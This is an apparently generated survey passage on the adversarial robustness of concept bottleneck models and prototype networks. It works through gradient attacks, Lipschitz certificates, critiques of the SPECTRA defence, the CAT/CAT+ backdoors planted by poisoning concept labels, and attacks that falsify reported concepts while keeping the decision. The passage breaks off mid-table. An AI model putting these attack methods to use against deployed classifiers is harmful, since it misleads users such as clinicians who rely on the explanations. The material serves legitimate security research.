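# Adversarial robustness of interpretable models with neural components

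## Interpretable models and the neural networks inside them

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow the steps from its intermediate quantities to its decision. Most interpretable models for photographs, scans or text still use an ordinary neural network, called the neural component, to compute those quantities from the raw input, and nobody can interpret the network itself. Small deliberate changes to an input can mislead neural networks, so they may also mislead the interpretable models that contain them.

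Some interpretable models have no neural component. A risk score assigns a few points to each of a few recorded facts and converts the total into a probability. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, trace the practice to a 1928 parole model and give the example of CHADS2, a stroke score whose variables and points a panel of experts chose. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or more and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 1.9% and a total of 6 to 18.2%. An 80-year-old with hypertension and an earlier stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, a risk of 8.5%. A similar table from *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), a study of reoffending, gives one point each for being 31 or younger at the current charge, for four or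 more earlier misdemeanour charges, and for any charge in the last three years.

People can manipulate a risk score by falsifying a record. But the form lists diabetes as either present or absent, so a false entry can't be imperceptibly small. Someone else can check the entry, and the table shows its exact effect. A false diabetes diagnosis would raise the estimated risk for the patient above from 8.5% to 12.5%.

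### Models that start from images or text

A single pixel means little to a reader, so a table that assigns points to each pixel would not explain a model's prediction. Designers therefore use a neural component to process the pixels first and make only the later steps interpretable.

The readable quantities in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) are concepts, which are properties with human names such as "bone spur" or "black wing". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form. A concept predictor g maps the input x to a list of concept values, and a head h computes the decision from those values alone, so the whole model is h(g(x)). In the paper's model for bird photographs, g was a standard image network (Inception-v3) and h was a single linear layer, so a reader could look up how much each attribute counted towards each species. In its model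 for knee x-rays, g was another standard network (ResNet-18), which estimated ten findings that radiologists use to grade osteoarthritis. The head was a small three-layer network, which is harder to read than a linear layer, but a user could still inspect the ten findings and change them.

Changing the predicted findings is called an intervention. If g predicts a bone spur where there is only an artefact, a radiologist can overwrite the prediction and the head recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted findings with the annotated ones, the typical error in the grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

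A self-explaining neural network keeps the form of a linear regression but lets its coefficients vary with the input. In the notation used here, the design of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, computes

θ₁(x)·g₁(x) + θ₂(x)·g₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)·gₖ(x),

where each gᵢ(x) is a concept value and each θᵢ(x) is the relevance of that concept for this particular input. A penalty during training discourages the relevances from changing abruptly between similar inputs. A person can read the sum. In the usual version, however, neural networks produce both the concept values and the relevances, and the concepts arrive without names. The user has to work out what a concept stands for from the training examples that score highest on it; among handwritten digits, one concept turned out to respond mostly to diagonal strokes.

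Prototype networks use examples in place of named concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which passes a photograph through an ordinary convolutional network to obtain a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors. The model stores ten prototypes for each species, each of them the feature vector of a patch from a training photograph. For every prototype, the model finds the closest grid cell and converts its distance d into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + a)), where a is a small constant. The score is high when d is close to zero. The total for each species is a weighted sum of these scores. In the paper's worked example, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for similarity to a stored head and 4.392 for similarity to a stored wing. A reader can inspect the matched patches, the scores and the weights. However, the model measures distance between the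 network's feature vectors, so two patches it treats as close may not look alike to a person.

Other designs feed a network's estimates to a set of rules or a probabilistic model. In *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), a network estimates attributes such as colour and shape, and a readable circuit computes the class from those estimates.

| Model | What a person can read | What the neural component computes |
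|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Facts, points and total | Nothing; there is none |
| Concept bottleneck model | Concept values, and the weights of a linear head | The concept values |
| Self-explaining neural network | The sum of concept times relevance | Both the concepts and their relevances |
| Prototype network | Matched patches, similarity scores, class weights | The features whose distances give the scores |
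| Network with a reasoner | Rules or probabilities from attributes to classes | The attributes |

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes prototype networks and concept bottleneck models (CBMs) in the same notation. A network encodes the input, a second function turns the encoding into prototype similarities or concept values, and a classification layer uses these to predict the class. In both families, a change to the input passes through the network before it reaches anything a person can read.

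### Training a concept bottleneck model

Training data for a CBM consist of inputs x, annotated concepts c and correct answers y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

- Independent training fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits h to predict y from the annotated c. Only in use does h receive the imperfect estimates of g.
- Sequential training fits g first and leaves it fixed, then fits h to the outputs of g. The head can adapt to the typical mistakes of g, but g gets no signal from the final task.
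- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + λ·Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C measures the error in each concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

The joint model approaches an ordinary black box with a narrow middle layer as λ approaches zero, and the sequential model as λ approaches infinity. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 on the bird photographs. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test images, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for a standard network. Joint training closed most of the gap with the standard network because it could reshape the concepts to suit the task. However, interventions worked best on the independently trained model.

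Developers also choose which form of the concepts to pass to the head. A soft concept is a number between 0 and 1, or the unbounded score from which that number is computed. A thresholded or "hard" concept is 1 if the soft value is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) adds a compromise that draws several random sets of zeros and ones, using the soft values as probabilities, and averages the resulting decisions.

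The choice matters because soft values can carry concept leakage, which is information beyond the named concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this by removing every four and five from a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained g to estimate only "is a four" and "is a five", then trained h to tell odd digits from even ones using those two estimates. Both concepts were absent from every image, so h should have done no better than chance (50%), but it reached 69%. The soft value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", and that distance differs from digit to digit. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained g before introducing the parity task, so leakage does not require joint training, although joint training makes it worse. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as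 Intended?* (2021) reports that jointly trained models predicted the target better than correct concept values alone would allow.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Here Ĉᵢ is the value that g computes for concept i, Cᵢ is the concept's true label, and Y is the answer. Task leakage occurs when the computed value carries more information about the answer than the true label does, so I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). Inter-concept leakage occurs when the computed value carries more information about some other concept j than the true label of i does, so I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

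Researchers disagree about whether thresholding prevents leakage. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a model with thresholded concepts cannot leak by definition. The experiments in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) support this view. On data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer, thresholding reduced accuracy to near 50%, about what would be expected without leakage. Yet Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless thresholded concepts could together capture a good deal about the data. Both findings can be true. One yes-or-no value carries little information, but a hundred of them can identify an image quite precisely, so thresholding probably reduces leakage without eliminating it.

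Espinosa Zarlenga argues against eliminating all leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model with no concept for "scales" can hardly recognise reptiles unless some extra information gets through. He calls such leakage benign if interventions still work. But it weakens security, because it lets the pixels influence the decision in ways that no named concept describes.

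### An adversarial example in numbers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. To see how this works, suppose a toy model predicts the concept "irregular border" from the brightness of four pixels, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means the concept is present.

| Pixel | Weight | Original | Altered |
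|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Total | | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The gradient of the total with respect to the pixels is the direction in which the total rises fastest, and for a linear model it is the list of weights. To lower the total, the attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount, here 0.05, against the sign of its weight. Together, these changes lower the total by 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 0.35. Under the standard logistic function, the probability falls from 55% to 46%, so "irregular border" disappears from the explanation.

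Real images make this far easier because they have so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If the weights average only 0.01 in size, moving every value by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, shifts the total by about 5.9, enough to take a probability from 95% to 5%. A deep network is not linear, but it is often nearly linear over small distances, and software routinely computes its gradient.

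### Attacks, defences and how to measure them

A statement about robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A perturbation budget ε usually limits how much the attacker can change. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, write this limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image and the norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. In the toy example, this norm is 0.05. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the summed squares, is 0.10 for the same change, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is also given.

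For a linear model, one step finds the worst change within the budget. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so attackers use projected gradient descent (PGD). They take a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error, recompute the gradient, and repeat. Whenever a value leaves the budget, they project it back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel's original brightness is 0.60 and ε = 0.05, they move a value of 0.53 back to 0.55. This form of PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the model's structure and weights.

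Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker, so a weak attack overstates robustness. For example, if a defender rounds every pixel before it enters the network, the gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Plain PGD then has no direction to follow and fails, which makes the model appear secure. An adaptive attack, designed for that particular defence, replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients and may well succeed.

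The standard defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developers run an attack such as PGD on the current model, then adjust the weights to reduce the error on the attacked inputs. This takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. It provides evidence, but not proof, that the model resists attacks.

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to the input within the budget alters the output. The toy model allows an exact proof. A budget of ε can move its total by at most 7ε, so no change smaller than 0.20/7, about 0.029 per pixel, can make the concept disappear. For deep networks, some methods compute similar bounds through every layer. Others add random noise to many copies of the input and take the most common output, which gives a guarantee at a stated level of confidence. A certificate applies only to the norm and budget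 it was computed for, and it doesn't show that the original output was correct.

### The bird photographs

Most of the experiments on these models use one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues explain that a single crowdworker without special knowledge of birds supplied each annotation, and that the workers often disagreed. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species and used those as the concepts.

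The vote removes noise, but it also assigns wing labels to photographs that don't show the wings. For such a photograph, g can predict "black wings" correctly only from other cues, perhaps by recognising a crow. This makes high concept accuracy on CUB weaker evidence that g detects the named properties.

Interpretable models are nearly as accurate as black boxes on unaltered photographs from this dataset. The best concept bottleneck of Koh and colleagues trailed their standard network by 2.4 percentage points, and ProtoPNet, on cropped photographs, was at most 3.5 points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes. To change the species that the concept bottleneck predicts, an attacker has to work through 112 named values and a head whose weights anyone can inspect, which may make the attack harder. But the network that produces those values is the same Inception-v3 that serves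 as the black box in the comparison, and its gradients are just as easy to compute. This raises the question of how much of a black box's vulnerability remains when only the first stage is opaque.

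## How a small change to the input reaches the decision through the concepts

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the pixels affect the decision only through the concept values. An attacker therefore has to change the image so that the concept predictor g moves these values far enough to change the output of the head h. For a linear head, the smallest sufficient change in the concept values has an exact formula. The smallest sufficient change to the image depends on the neural network, and can usually only be bounded or estimated.

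### The distance to the decision boundary

A linear head gives class k the score wₖ·c + bₖ, where c is the list of concept values, wₖ is the list of weights for that class and bₖ is a constant called the bias. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it predicts class y and the attacker wants class t. The margin is the difference between the two scores:

m = (w_y − w_t)·c + (b_y − b_t).

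A change δ in the concepts changes the margin by v·δ, where v = w_y − w_t is the weight difference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most ‖v‖·‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The attacker therefore needs a δ of length at least m/‖v‖ to bring the margin m to zero. The change δ = −(m/‖v‖²)·v has exactly that length, and any further step in the same direction puts t ahead of y. With more than two classes, the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest value of m/‖v‖ over all rival classes t.

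Take a head with three concepts and two classes, in which the weight difference is (2, 1.5, −1) and the bias difference is −1.5.

| Concept | Weight difference | Original value | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.507 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.295 |
| Margin | | 1.40 | −0.01 |

The length of the weight difference is √(4 + 2.25 + 1) = 2.69, so the distance to the boundary is 1.40/2.69 = 0.52. The altered values lie just beyond the boundary, so the decision flips. But no concept has crossed 0.5, so someone who reads values above 0.5 as "present" would see concepts 1 and 2 present and concept 3 absent both before and after the attack. An attacker can search directly for an image that changes the class but keeps the reported concepts the same.

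Thresholding the concepts closes that route. The head now receives (1, 1, 0), and the margin is 2. Switching off concept 1 lowers the margin by 2, which produces a tie. Switching off concept 2 lowers it by 1.5, and switching on concept 3 lowers it by 1. No single flip reverses the decision, but any two do. For any linear head on yes-or-no concepts, the smallest number of flips that reverses the decision can be found by taking the flips that lower the margin, largest first, until their combined effect exceeds it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, certify how many concept flips a classifier can withstand when it takes a vote over randomly flipped concepts.

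In this example, however, thresholding doesn't force the attacker to make a larger change to g's output. The network still computes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 before rounding. Pushing the first two values just below 0.5 takes a change of length √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.50, slightly less than the 0.52 needed without thresholding. The benefit of thresholding is that the attack now makes two of the reported concepts wrong, so a person who compares them with the image might notice.

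### From concept values to pixels

A function g is L-Lipschitz if ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′. The Lipschitz constant L is the most by which g can amplify a change. If the concepts have to move by m/‖v‖ to change the decision, the image has to change by at least

m / (L·‖v‖).

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) gives a formula linking concept change to input change in CBMs. The formula is a special case of an older result about classifiers in general, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives as margin/(√2·L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole score function and the change is measured by Euclidean length. Both formulas are robustness certificates, which rule out attacks below a certain size but don't show that an attack just above that size exists.

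The certificate's usefulness depends on the value of L, but computing the exact constant of a deep network is intractable in general. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound that is easier to compute. This bound usually overstates L by a wide margin, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most. Many concept predictors are residual networks, in which each block adds the output of its inner layers to its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the constant of such a block by 1 plus the constant of its inner layers. If the inner layers of every block had a constant of 1, the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 alone would give a bound of 2⁸ = 256.

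In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) compared this product with an estimate of how steep a network is close to individual images. For a ResNet-110 with ordinary training, the product was 2.34 × 10¹⁰ and the local estimate was 235. Training on images with heavy random noise cut the local estimate to 3.8, while the product rose to 1.32 × 10¹¹. If g in the worked example had the constants from ordinary training, the smallest change to the image that could flip the decision would be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ by the product and 0.002 by the local estimate. With the local estimate after noise training, it would be about 0.14. These networks were image classifiers, not concept predictors, so the figures only indicate the scale. The local estimates can't serve as certificates, because the search for the steepest direction may miss it and give too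 low a value.

Proven upper bounds on the local constant avoid this problem. A bound that holds within distance ε of an image can certify robustness only up to that distance. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed such bounds for one network with conventional training and one with robust training. At every region size tested, the robustly trained network had smaller constants and attacks on it failed more often.

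Designers can also fix L in advance. Brau and colleagues describe networks in which no layer can increase the size of a change. One way to do this is to divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. The constant of the whole network is then at most 1. Training must also increase the margins, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero. Brau and colleagues add that a standard attention layer, the building block of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

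Even with a constant of 1, the certificate in the worked example would cover only changes of length up to 0.52. Shifting every brightness value of a 224-by-224 colour image by one step out of 255 is invisible, but this change has length √150,528/255 = 1.52, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that the decision stays the same. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the same shift has length 0.22, which the certificate covers.

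An attacker can find the most damaging direction for a small change without knowing L. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the concepts with respect to the pixels. A small change δ to the image changes the margin by about v·(Jδ), so the margin falls fastest in the direction −Jᵀv. Bringing the margin m to zero takes a change of size roughly m/‖Jᵀv‖, which is never smaller than the certificate. One backward pass computes Jᵀv, as it would the gradient of an uninterpretable network, and PGD repeats the calculation at every step. The readable head adds only one multiplication by v. If the budget limits the change to each pixel separately, the margin falls by up to ε times the sum of the sizes of the entries in Jᵀv, as in the four-pixel example.

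### Sridhar's attack and the SPECTRA defence

Sridhar's main attack is the concept shift derived above. Given the head's weights and a list of concept values, the formula returns the shortest shift that makes t overtake y. A second version handles all rival classes at once by solving a system of equations. It leaves every other class tied just below t, which can require a much longer shift than the attack needs.

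An input's attackability is the inverse of the length of δ, the smallest shift that changes the decision, so inputs near a boundary have high attackability. The defence, SPECTRA, adds the term −log(1 + ‖δ‖²) to the training loss, with a weight λₛ that sets how strongly training rewards long shifts. Sridhar tested SPECTRA on 15 bird species from CUB, using a ResNet-18 followed by a linear layer for all 312 attributes and a linear head.

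| λₛ | Perturbation norm | Accuracy | Difference from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.46 | 72.2% | 0 |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 77.3% | +5.1 |
| 0.075 | 0.84 | 73.3% | +1.1 |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 70.7% | −1.5 |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 70.2% | −2.0 |
| 0.092 | 236.07 | 60.2% | −12.0 |
| 0.100 | 4,249.58 | 61.6% | −10.6 |
| 0.300 | about 49 million | 54.9% | −17.3 |
| 1.000 | about 37 million | 46.0% | −26.2 |

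Sridhar calls the jump at λₛ = 0.083 a phase transition to a robust regime and recommends that setting. Several of the paper's claims conflict with its own definitions and results, as the calculations below show.

The abstract combines results from two different models when it reports that SPECTRA raises the norm from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. The model with a norm of 4,249.58 has an accuracy of 61.6%, 10.6 percentage points below the baseline. The model with a norm of 14.30 is 2.0 points below the baseline, but even that comparison is uncertain because the 15 species have only about 880 photographs in total. If half of these form the test set, sampling error alone is about two points.

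The larger norms can't be distances to a decision boundary. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values are at most √312 = 17.7 apart. If the nearest boundary were 4,249 away, the head would assign every possible list to the same class, and accuracy would be near 1 in 15, or 7%. The norm of 14.30 looks impossible too. The class stays the same everywhere closer to a correctly classified point than its nearest boundary. These regions can't overlap for two points of different classes, so the two points' distances to the boundary add up to at most 17.7 and average at most 8.8. Sridhar calls the norm "relative" without defining the word, but rescaling doesn't seem to explain the values, since each norm is 1 divided by the attackability that the paper reports for the same model. The second version of the attack may be the cause. When training makes the class weights nearly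 alike, the point at which all the rivals tie can be extremely far away, even though a much shorter shift would change the decision.

A harder attack in concept space is not necessarily a harder attack in pixel space, although Sridhar argues that it is. Theorem 1 of the paper wrongly asserts that if one concept change is longer than another, the smallest image change that produces it is longer too, by at least the difference divided by L. A counterexample is g(x₁, x₂) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂), which is invertible and has L = 10. Producing the concept change (0, 0.1) requires changing x₂ by 1, while the concept change (0.2, 0), which is twice as long, requires changing x₁ by only 0.02. The lower bound m/(L·‖v‖) still holds, because it doesn't compare the image changes that different concept changes require. But a defence that lengthens the shortest concept shift may also turn it towards concepts that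 g makes easy to move, and the attack on the image then becomes easier.

SPECTRA does little to prevent this, because the published algorithm computes its extra loss term from the annotated concepts rather than the outputs of g. The term depends only on the weights and biases of the head, so it does not directly train g to resist changes in the pixels. It also uses the squared length of the shift, which is the same on either side of the boundary. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving a misclassified example further into the wrong class, which may contribute to the fall in accuracy at high λₛ.

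The paper's only evidence on real image attacks is two albatross photographs, one attacked with PGD and the other with noise. Both attacks changed the undefended model's prediction and failed against SPECTRA, but two photographs are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed. The baseline norm of 0.46 is plausible, and it suggests that an ordinary head's boundaries lie close to the data compared with the 17.7 available. The experiments don't measure how much the pixels must change to cover that distance, with or without SPECTRA.

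### Backdoors planted through the concept labels

The attacks so far alter an input to a trained model. A backdoor attack instead plants a response during training, which a chosen trigger later sets off. Prototype networks can carry backdoors too, but CBMs give attackers an additional means of planting them because their training data include concept annotations. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this method in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, using an attack called CAT and a stronger variant, CAT+.

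Lai and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the training data and alter a small share of it, but doesn't control the model's structure or the training process. In the altered examples, the attacker leaves the photographs unchanged, sets a fixed group of concepts to preset values (the trigger), and changes the class label to a target class. The attacker wants the trained model to behave normally on ordinary concept values but predict the target class when the trigger values appear. CAT uses concepts that matter little for recognising the target class, while CAT+ chooses concepts and values by their statistical association with that class. Lai and colleagues consider the threat realistic because many datasets rely on crowdworkers or public checklists for annotations.

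The main experiments used 20 of 116 concepts as the trigger on CUB and 17 of 85 on Animals with Attributes (AwA), a dataset of 50 animal classes. Without poisoning, the models were 80.7% accurate on CUB and 84.7% on AwA. The success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present.

| Dataset | Share of training data altered | Success, random concepts | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ | Accuracy without trigger, CAT+ |
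|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2% | 0.4% | 24.4% | 77.7% | 80.3% |
| CUB | 5% | 1.3% | 35.9% | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| CUB | 10% | 5.8% | 59.3% | 93.0% | 75.5% |
| AwA | 2% | 1.6% | 31.4% | 25.3% | 82.9% |
| AwA | 5% | 2.8% | 50.0% | 45.4% | 80.6% |
| AwA | 10% | 9.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% | 77.0% |

These rates come from writing the trigger directly into the concept values at test time, which bypasses g. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could submit only an image, so they trained a second network to alter photographs so that g would output the trigger. With this attack, the success rate on CUB fell from 93.0% to 53.3%. The altered photographs had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.4 decibels, or a typical change of about 6 brightness steps out of 255.

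The 53.3% figure is more relevant to a deployed system, but it combines the backdoor with a second attack, because the altered photograph is itself an adversarial example against g. Someone who can force 20 concepts to chosen values by changing pixels could perhaps push an unpoisoned model into the target class too. Running the same kind of image attack on a clean model would show how much the backdoor adds. The results also depend on the target class. The main experiments targeted class 0, which was among the most vulnerable, and the attack had little effect for some other classes.

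Lai and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the accuracy lost to the trigger, which is the share of altered training data times the average loss per example. Their own results exceed this bound. With 10% of the data altered, the bound is at most 10 percentage points, but a success rate of 93.0% means that accuracy on the triggered images is at most 7%, compared with 75.5% overall without the trigger.

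The trigger was hard for people to spot in the concept values. Three computer-vision specialists each looked at 30 triggered and 30 clean examples. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered examples found with the share of flagged examples that were triggered, were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. Labelling every example as triggered would also score 0.67. A linear head might have made the backdoor easier to find, because its weights would show many supposedly irrelevant concepts counting towards one class. The head in these experiments had a hidden layer of 512 units, so it had no single weight linking each concept to each class.

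A simpler check of the training data would probably have exposed the attack. Each of the 200 species makes up about 0.5% of CUB, so relabelling another 2% of the data as the target species makes that class about five times its normal size, and relabelling 10% makes it about 21 times as large. The attack would be easier to hide in a dataset with fewer or less balanced classes.

Lai and colleagues tested one existing detector, Neural Cleanse, against CAT. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest image pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class, and it treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. It flagged classes 16 and 44 but missed class 0, the real target. This is unsurprising because it searches pixels, while the planted trigger is a combination of concepts. A similar search over the head's 116 inputs would be a fairer test of whether standard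 methods fail.

*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much of the same group, proposes a defence called ConceptGuard. It groups the concepts by the meaning of their names, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. With 5% of the data altered, using four groups on CUB reduced the success rate of CAT from 44.7% to 11.6% and that of CAT+ from 89.7% to 17.2%. Accuracy on clean images did not drop noticeably.

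The results vary erratically with the number of groups. On AwA, four groups cut CAT+ from 63.8% to 5.4% but left CAT at 48.8%, compared with 48.2% without the defence. Five groups cut CAT to 10.5%, but CAT+ rose to 67.5%. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell from these figures how many groups are safe, although ten groups worked fairly well against both attacks on both datasets.

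ConceptGuard also has a proof that the vote can't change if the trigger is small enough. The limit is half the winner's lead in votes, which is at most 2 concepts with four groups and 3 with six. The triggers in the experiments had 20 and 17 concepts, so the proof covers none of them. The proof also assumes that poisoning doesn't affect a classifier whose group contains no trigger concept. But the attack changes the class labels of the altered examples, and every group's classifier trains on those labels. The measured reductions are therefore the only support for the defence, and they come from attacks that were not designed to defeat it.

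## Attacks that make the reported concepts disagree with the decision

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) shows its user both concepts and a decision, and an attacker can change either one without changing the other. Changing only the concepts gives the user a correct answer with a false explanation, while changing only the decision gives a wrong answer with an explanation that still matches the image. Sridhar's attack instead changes the concepts in order to change the decision.

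### The decision stays and the concepts change

Sinha and colleagues introduced the first of these failures in an early study of attacks on CBMs. Their attacker knows the model and looks for a change δ to the image x that solves

maximise G(g(x), g(x + δ)),

subject to three constraints: the head h assigns the same class to g(x + δ) as to g(x), ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The function G counts the changes that the attacker wants, and a concept counts as present if its value is at least 0.5.

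- In an erasure attack, G counts the targeted concepts that go from present to absent.
- In an introduction attack, G counts the targeted concepts that go from absent to present.
- A confounding attack does both at once.

A count has zero gradient until some concept crosses 0.5, so it can't guide the search. The attack therefore optimizes the concept values themselves. It also adds a term that rewards a high score for the original class, and it stops if the class changes anyway.

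The same-class constraint is easy to satisfy when the decision has a large margin. In the three-concept head of the previous section, the original values were 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, and the margin was 1.40. Moving concept 2 down to 0.49 and concept 3 up to 0.51 reduces that margin by 1.5 × 0.31 + 1 × 0.41 = 0.875. The reported concepts now omit one that is present and include one that is absent, but the decision does not change. A defence that only increases the concept shift needed to change the class, as SPECTRA aims to do, would let this attacker alter the concepts further without changing the class.

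In a knee x-ray example from Sinha and colleagues, the attack makes the value for bone spurs on the outer side of the femur very high but leaves the predicted severity grade unchanged. They warn that a doctor might respond with expensive medicines or even surgery for a problem that doesn't exist.

They tested the attacks on three datasets. ConceptMNIST has handwritten digits with 12 concepts, one for each digit plus curved lines and straight lines. The others are the bird photographs (CUB) with 112 concepts and the knee x-rays of the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) with ten. Besides joint and sequential training, they tried a hybrid that trains only g for the first half of the epochs, then g and h together at a lower learning rate. The last two columns of the table show their defence, Robust Concept Learning (RCL).

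| Attack and measure | Data | Joint | Sequential | Hybrid | Joint + RCL | Hybrid + RCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: targeted concepts removed | ConceptMNIST | 67% | 44% | 51% | 22% | 18% |
| | CUB | 66% | 56% | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| | OAI | 62% | 54% | 54% | 5% | 1% |
| Introduction: false concepts, as a share of those originally present | ConceptMNIST | 114% | 71% | 102% | 18% | 13% |
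| | CUB | 33% | 30% | 31% | 13% | 23% |
| Confounding: overlap of concept sets before and after | ConceptMNIST | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| | CUB | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Confounding: mean change in concept value | OAI | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.0058 | 0.0019 |

The erasure attack targets one concept at a time and makes a new image for each, so 66% on CUB means that about two thirds of the attempts succeeded. The knee concepts are continuous, so erasing one counts as successful if its value moves by more than 2. The overlap is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either, and lower values mean a more successful attack. All the figures come from 500 random test images per dataset, excluding those that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly.

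Some of the resulting explanations are contradictory. A digit in ConceptMNIST has two or three concepts, so an introduction rate of 114% means the average attacked image gained more than two false ones. Only two of the 12 concepts describe lines, so at least one of the additions was usually a second digit. A reader would notice an image reported as both a 4 and a 7, but a false wing colour among 112 bird attributes is much harder to spot.

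Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, because the concepts may pick up spurious correlations with the class. The erasure results support this. The confounding results on the knee data suggest the opposite, since the mean change was 1.06 for sequential training and 0.57 for joint training. On CUB, the gap in introduction rates is smaller than the variation between training runs.

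Another weakness of the knee results is that the tables don't show how much the grade changed. The model outputs a grade on a continuous scale, so "the same class" has no direct meaning, and the attack only penalises changes in the grade.

The budgets are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no units for ε, which is 0.2 for CUB, 30 for ConceptMNIST and 10 for the knee images. If pixels run from 0 to 1, budgets of 30 and 10 impose no limit, and 0.2 on CUB equals 51 of 255 brightness levels, which could be visible. The erasure attack also takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it could never move a pixel by more than 0.1. Doubling the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 should therefore make no difference, yet the attack's success on CUB rises from 65% to 99%. If the budgets count brightness levels instead, 0.2 is less than one level, and rounding would remove the change when the image was saved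 as an ordinary file. The results therefore show that g can be misled while the predicted class stays the same, but not how small a change is enough.

*Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the same-class constraint limits the attacker. Its models recognise classes that had no training images. A network predicts attributes from the photograph, and the model picks the class whose listed attributes are most similar. The paper attacks the attributes with and without the class held fixed, and records the mean squared error of the predicted attributes. These are the results for ReZSL, one of the three models, on classes it had not seen in training.

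| Dataset | No attack | Class held fixed, 10 steps | No constraint, 10 steps |
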